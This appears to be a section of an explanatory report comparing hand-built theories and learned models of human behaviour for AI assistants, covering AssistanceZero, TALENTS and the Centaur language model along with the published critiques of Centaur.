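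Some biases remain hard to identify even when the reward is known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to notice or ignore certain objects, and tried to infer these tendencies from 125 drives each. A tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, was easier to identify than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. The larger penalty meant that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the bias. An assistant that knows exactly what a driver wants could therefore watch more than a hundred safe drives and still have a poor estimate of a bias that might cause a serious crash.

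## Hand-built behavioural models compared with models learned from data

A designer who doesn't know which biases a driver has could train a neural network on recordings of people driving instead of using a theory. A theory leaves little to learn about each new person, and a designer can inspect it. The estimate of k, for example, shows why the assistant predicts that a passenger will give in. Learning from data helps because no list of biases is complete. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) describe a 2021 study in which Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 risky choice problems. The network rediscovered the curved value function of prospect theory. It also showed that the value people give an outcome depends on its context, in ways that none of the 21 existing theories captured.

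### A house that only one builder can see

In *Assistance Zero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant called AssistanceZero for the building game Minecraft. A person sees a transparent plan of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant helps build but can't see the plan. Both gain a point for each block either of them places or removes correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant can't keep a list of candidates the way the self-driving car did.

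A neural network takes in everything both players have done so far and estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's moves look promising and how well the rest of the game should go. The assistant uses these estimates in a Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a wall continues for another block and a 30% chance that the space should stay empty. Adding the block scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance that the wall continues were only 40%, adding the block would lose 0.2 on average, so waiting would be better. The network updates its estimate of the plan after every simulated move by the person, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by watching. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which did not estimate the plan separately, failed at this task. Most of the blocks it placed early in training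 were wrong, so it learned to place almost none.

AssistanceZero also needed simulated people to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of making them. Two of the models only pursued the reward, one of them approximately noisy-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The other three were hybrids that searched for high-scoring moves but stayed close to what the imitation model would do. One model of each kind gave these results:

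| Model of the player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Hybrid | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

An error of 1.98 means the hybrid typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 14%. For the noisy-rational model, the probability was about one in 200,000. That model had learned from the reward alone, so fitting its noise level to people might have helped. The imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated when it built a house by itself.

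The hybrid resembles the person with limited capacity who departs from a default way of acting only when the gain is large enough. In the hybrid, the default comes from recordings and the gain comes from the reward. In simulation, assistants trained with hybrid players worked best across all eight kinds of player, and those trained with reward-only players worked worst.

Sixteen real people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. How AssistanceZero responded to corrections impressed several of them. For example,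 when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can work out a real person's goal from a huge number of possibilities after learning about people from only five others. It doesn't show how much the hybrid model contributed, because the participants never worked with an AssistanceZero trained on a different model of the player.

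### Sorting partners into types

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that decides which of several types its partner belongs to. The researchers used a version of Overcooked with orders that expire and food that burns. They began with artificial players, some of them trained with extra reward for doing a particular job, such as boiling rice or washing dishes. A neural network compressed stretches of their play into short lists of numbers that helped predict their next actions, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar lists into types. TALENTS then practised with partners generated from each type.

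With a new partner, TALENTS starts by giving every type equal weight. After each action, it raises the weights of the types that predicted the action well, much as Bayes' rule would, then shares a small fraction of the total weight equally among all types. The sharing helps when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, and each action the partner takes after the change is three times as likely under the second type. If plain Bayes' rule had pushed the second type's weight down to 0.001, that type would need seven such actions to overtake the first. If TALENTS shared out 10% of the weight each time, the second type's weight could never fall below 0.05, and from there it would need three actions to overtake the first.

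Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of two other agents. The first was trained to play well with a population of partners, and the second, GAMMA, was also trained with generated partners. People rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the first agent, but Li and colleagues report no significant difference between its ratings and GAMMA's. The degrees of freedom in their tests suggest that, after they removed inactive and inattentive players, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

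TALENTS builds its types by clustering the habits of artificial players, without using any human play. A person it treats as a dishwasher may think that clean plates are the bottleneck, or may not have noticed that the rice is burning, and TALENTS responds the same way in both cases. This is often good enough in a kitchen where everyone wants the same thing, and it is close to what Duroselle proposed after failing to recover people's true view of the world. It would be less useful for an assistant that had to decide whether to tell the person that the rice is burning.

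### Centaur, the language model

Marcel Binz and others have tried to build one model that predicts how people behave in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They started with Meta's language model Llama and named the result Centaur because it is half human and half Llama. The name is confusing here because "centaur" also has an older sense, a human and a machine working together, which fits the passenger and the self-driving car. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) uses the older sense for teams in freestyle chess and for a hospital system that combined experts' intuition with an algorithm.

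Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur's average error was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama before this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory. In other words, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 0.64, and the psychologists' models gave it 0.57. Centaur won in all but one experiment. (The "64% accuracy" in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* is a different number, from a single study of economic games.)

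That comparison is a poor guide to which kind of model an assistant should use. Each of the psychologists' models had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input included the earlier choices of the person it was predicting. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the older models, which researchers usually fit to individuals, at a disadvantage. An assistant would revise its estimate of someone's k after every choice, but none of the psychologists' models in the main comparison did this.

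Centaur also predicted people's choices fairly well in some experiments outside its training data. One retold a familiar task as a story about magic carpets. Another was a slot-machine game with three machines, where the closest training experiments had two. Centaur's error on the three-machine game was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a psychologists' model fitted to the two-machine game.

### Does it read the question?

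People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict them quite well without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform the psychologists' models even with no description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's actual choices better than the psychologists' models did in all four. It did better with the original instructions, though, so it was using them to some extent.

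An assistant can reasonably use someone's past choices to predict their next one while the situation stays the same. A commuter who always takes route A will probably take it tomorrow. But if the situation changes, for example because roadworks close route A, those past choices no longer help much in predicting the next one.

Namazova and colleagues found a problem that matters more for planning, which is that a model can predict people's choices well but behave unlike them when it plays the game itself. They used a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until, without warning, the machines swap. A model that just repeats the player's last choice predicts most choices correctly, because people seldom switch, but if it played the game itself it would hardly ever switch. Centaur also predicted choices in this game well, but in some runs where it played, it kept choosing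 as if the machines had not swapped. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a model designed for the test beat it at both predicting and playing. An assistant that plans several steps ahead has to feed its own predictions of the person back into the simulation, so it needs a model that still behaves like the person when it generates the choices itself.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results when Centaur played by itself. In another slot-machine task, it earned and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that, unlike people, it didn't adjust its choices to the number of turns left.

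Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nothing in Centaur imposes basic human limits. In their tests, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from Science. An assistant that used Centaur to predict people's behaviour might overestimate their memory and fail to give them reminders they need.

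Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication. The best answer so far comes from Oh and Gobet, who trained 14 smaller models on the same data. They then hid what the participants had seen and the outcomes they got, leaving the choices and the layout of the text. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and their predictions fell below chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well these models predict, although the result applies to Oh and Gobet's models and not to Centaur itself. On experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 beat the best model that hadn't been trained on this data.

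### Language models as stand-ins for people

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a future chatbot could train with a second language model that plays the user, but an ordinary chatbot may be a bad choice for that role. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on data from about 208,000 people. They found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting human choices. The effect is small but growing, from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family of models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had never seen.

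In the same study, giving the models information about each participant, including age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, barely changed the predictions. An assistant with a user's profile would still have to observe what the user does.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explicit theory. In one experiment from its training data, people chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule didn't. They found that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority, so they replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula fitted as well as Centaur did and is easy to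 interpret, but they tested it on the same choices that had prompted the revision.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process and then checked the results on people. Language-model agents started with two theories of how people compare products, designed experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments on Centaur and rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real participants. The better one was typically wrong by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two starting theories. Theories that the same system had developed on real people were wrong by about 13 points, but they had the advantage of being developed from those same ten experiments.

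The starting theories were easy to beat, since both ignore how large the differences between products are. Still, the process produced a formula with a few adjustable numbers, which an assistant needs to infer from a person's choices how they decide. Jagadish and colleagues advise switching to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

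### On the same terms

| | Theory with a few unknowns | AssistanceZero | TALENTS | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the new person | a few choices, if the theory fits | none in advance | none in advance | none in advance, but earlier choices help |
| Outside the training tasks | applies widely, sometimes wrongly | new houses in the same game | new partners in the same game | mixed results |
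| Computing for each move | a planning problem for each candidate, sometimes solved in advance | a network, with an optional search | one prediction for each type | a model with 70 billion parameters |
| Real people it has helped | ten, with the cup-stacking robot | 16 | up to 119 | none in these studies |

The learned assistants need little computing power to run because most of the computation happens in training. An older gaming graphics card can run about 20 of AssistanceZero's simulations per move in real time, according to the appendix of *AssistanceZero* (2025), and in simulation the assistant did almost as well without search. Centaur's size may not be a lasting obstacle either. Oh and Gobet matched its performance with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, though only on the kinds of experiment it had trained on.

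Separating biases from preferences is harder. Passengers A and B behaved identically at their junction, so even a perfect model of behaviour would give the car no reason to treat them differently.

AssistanceZero avoids this problem because the researchers knew which house plan each recorded player was following. Its model of people could therefore learn how someone with a given goal behaves, mistakes included, much as in Shah and colleagues' most successful method. This approach works when the goal is a known blueprint, but there is no such record of what a passenger really wants for lunch.

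An assistant might also use Centaur to infer a passenger's traits from their actions. It could describe each candidate passenger in the text, one who loves doughnuts and one who wants the vegan lunch but gives in easily, and compare the probabilities Centaur assigns to the passenger's actions under each description. This would work only if the descriptions changed Centaur's predictions in the way the traits change people's behaviour. Personal details failed to improve predictions, which is discouraging, though those details covered things like age and education, not what someone was trying to do.

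The closest to a direct comparison is Laidlaw and colleagues' test of eight simulated players, in which the hybrid did better than both pure reward-seeking and pure imitation. None of the eight had a bias from behavioural economics, such as hyperbolic discounting. Centaur was compared with prospect theory, but only on predicting choices. Neither comparison shows which kind of model would help a real passenger more after two turns of the wheel.
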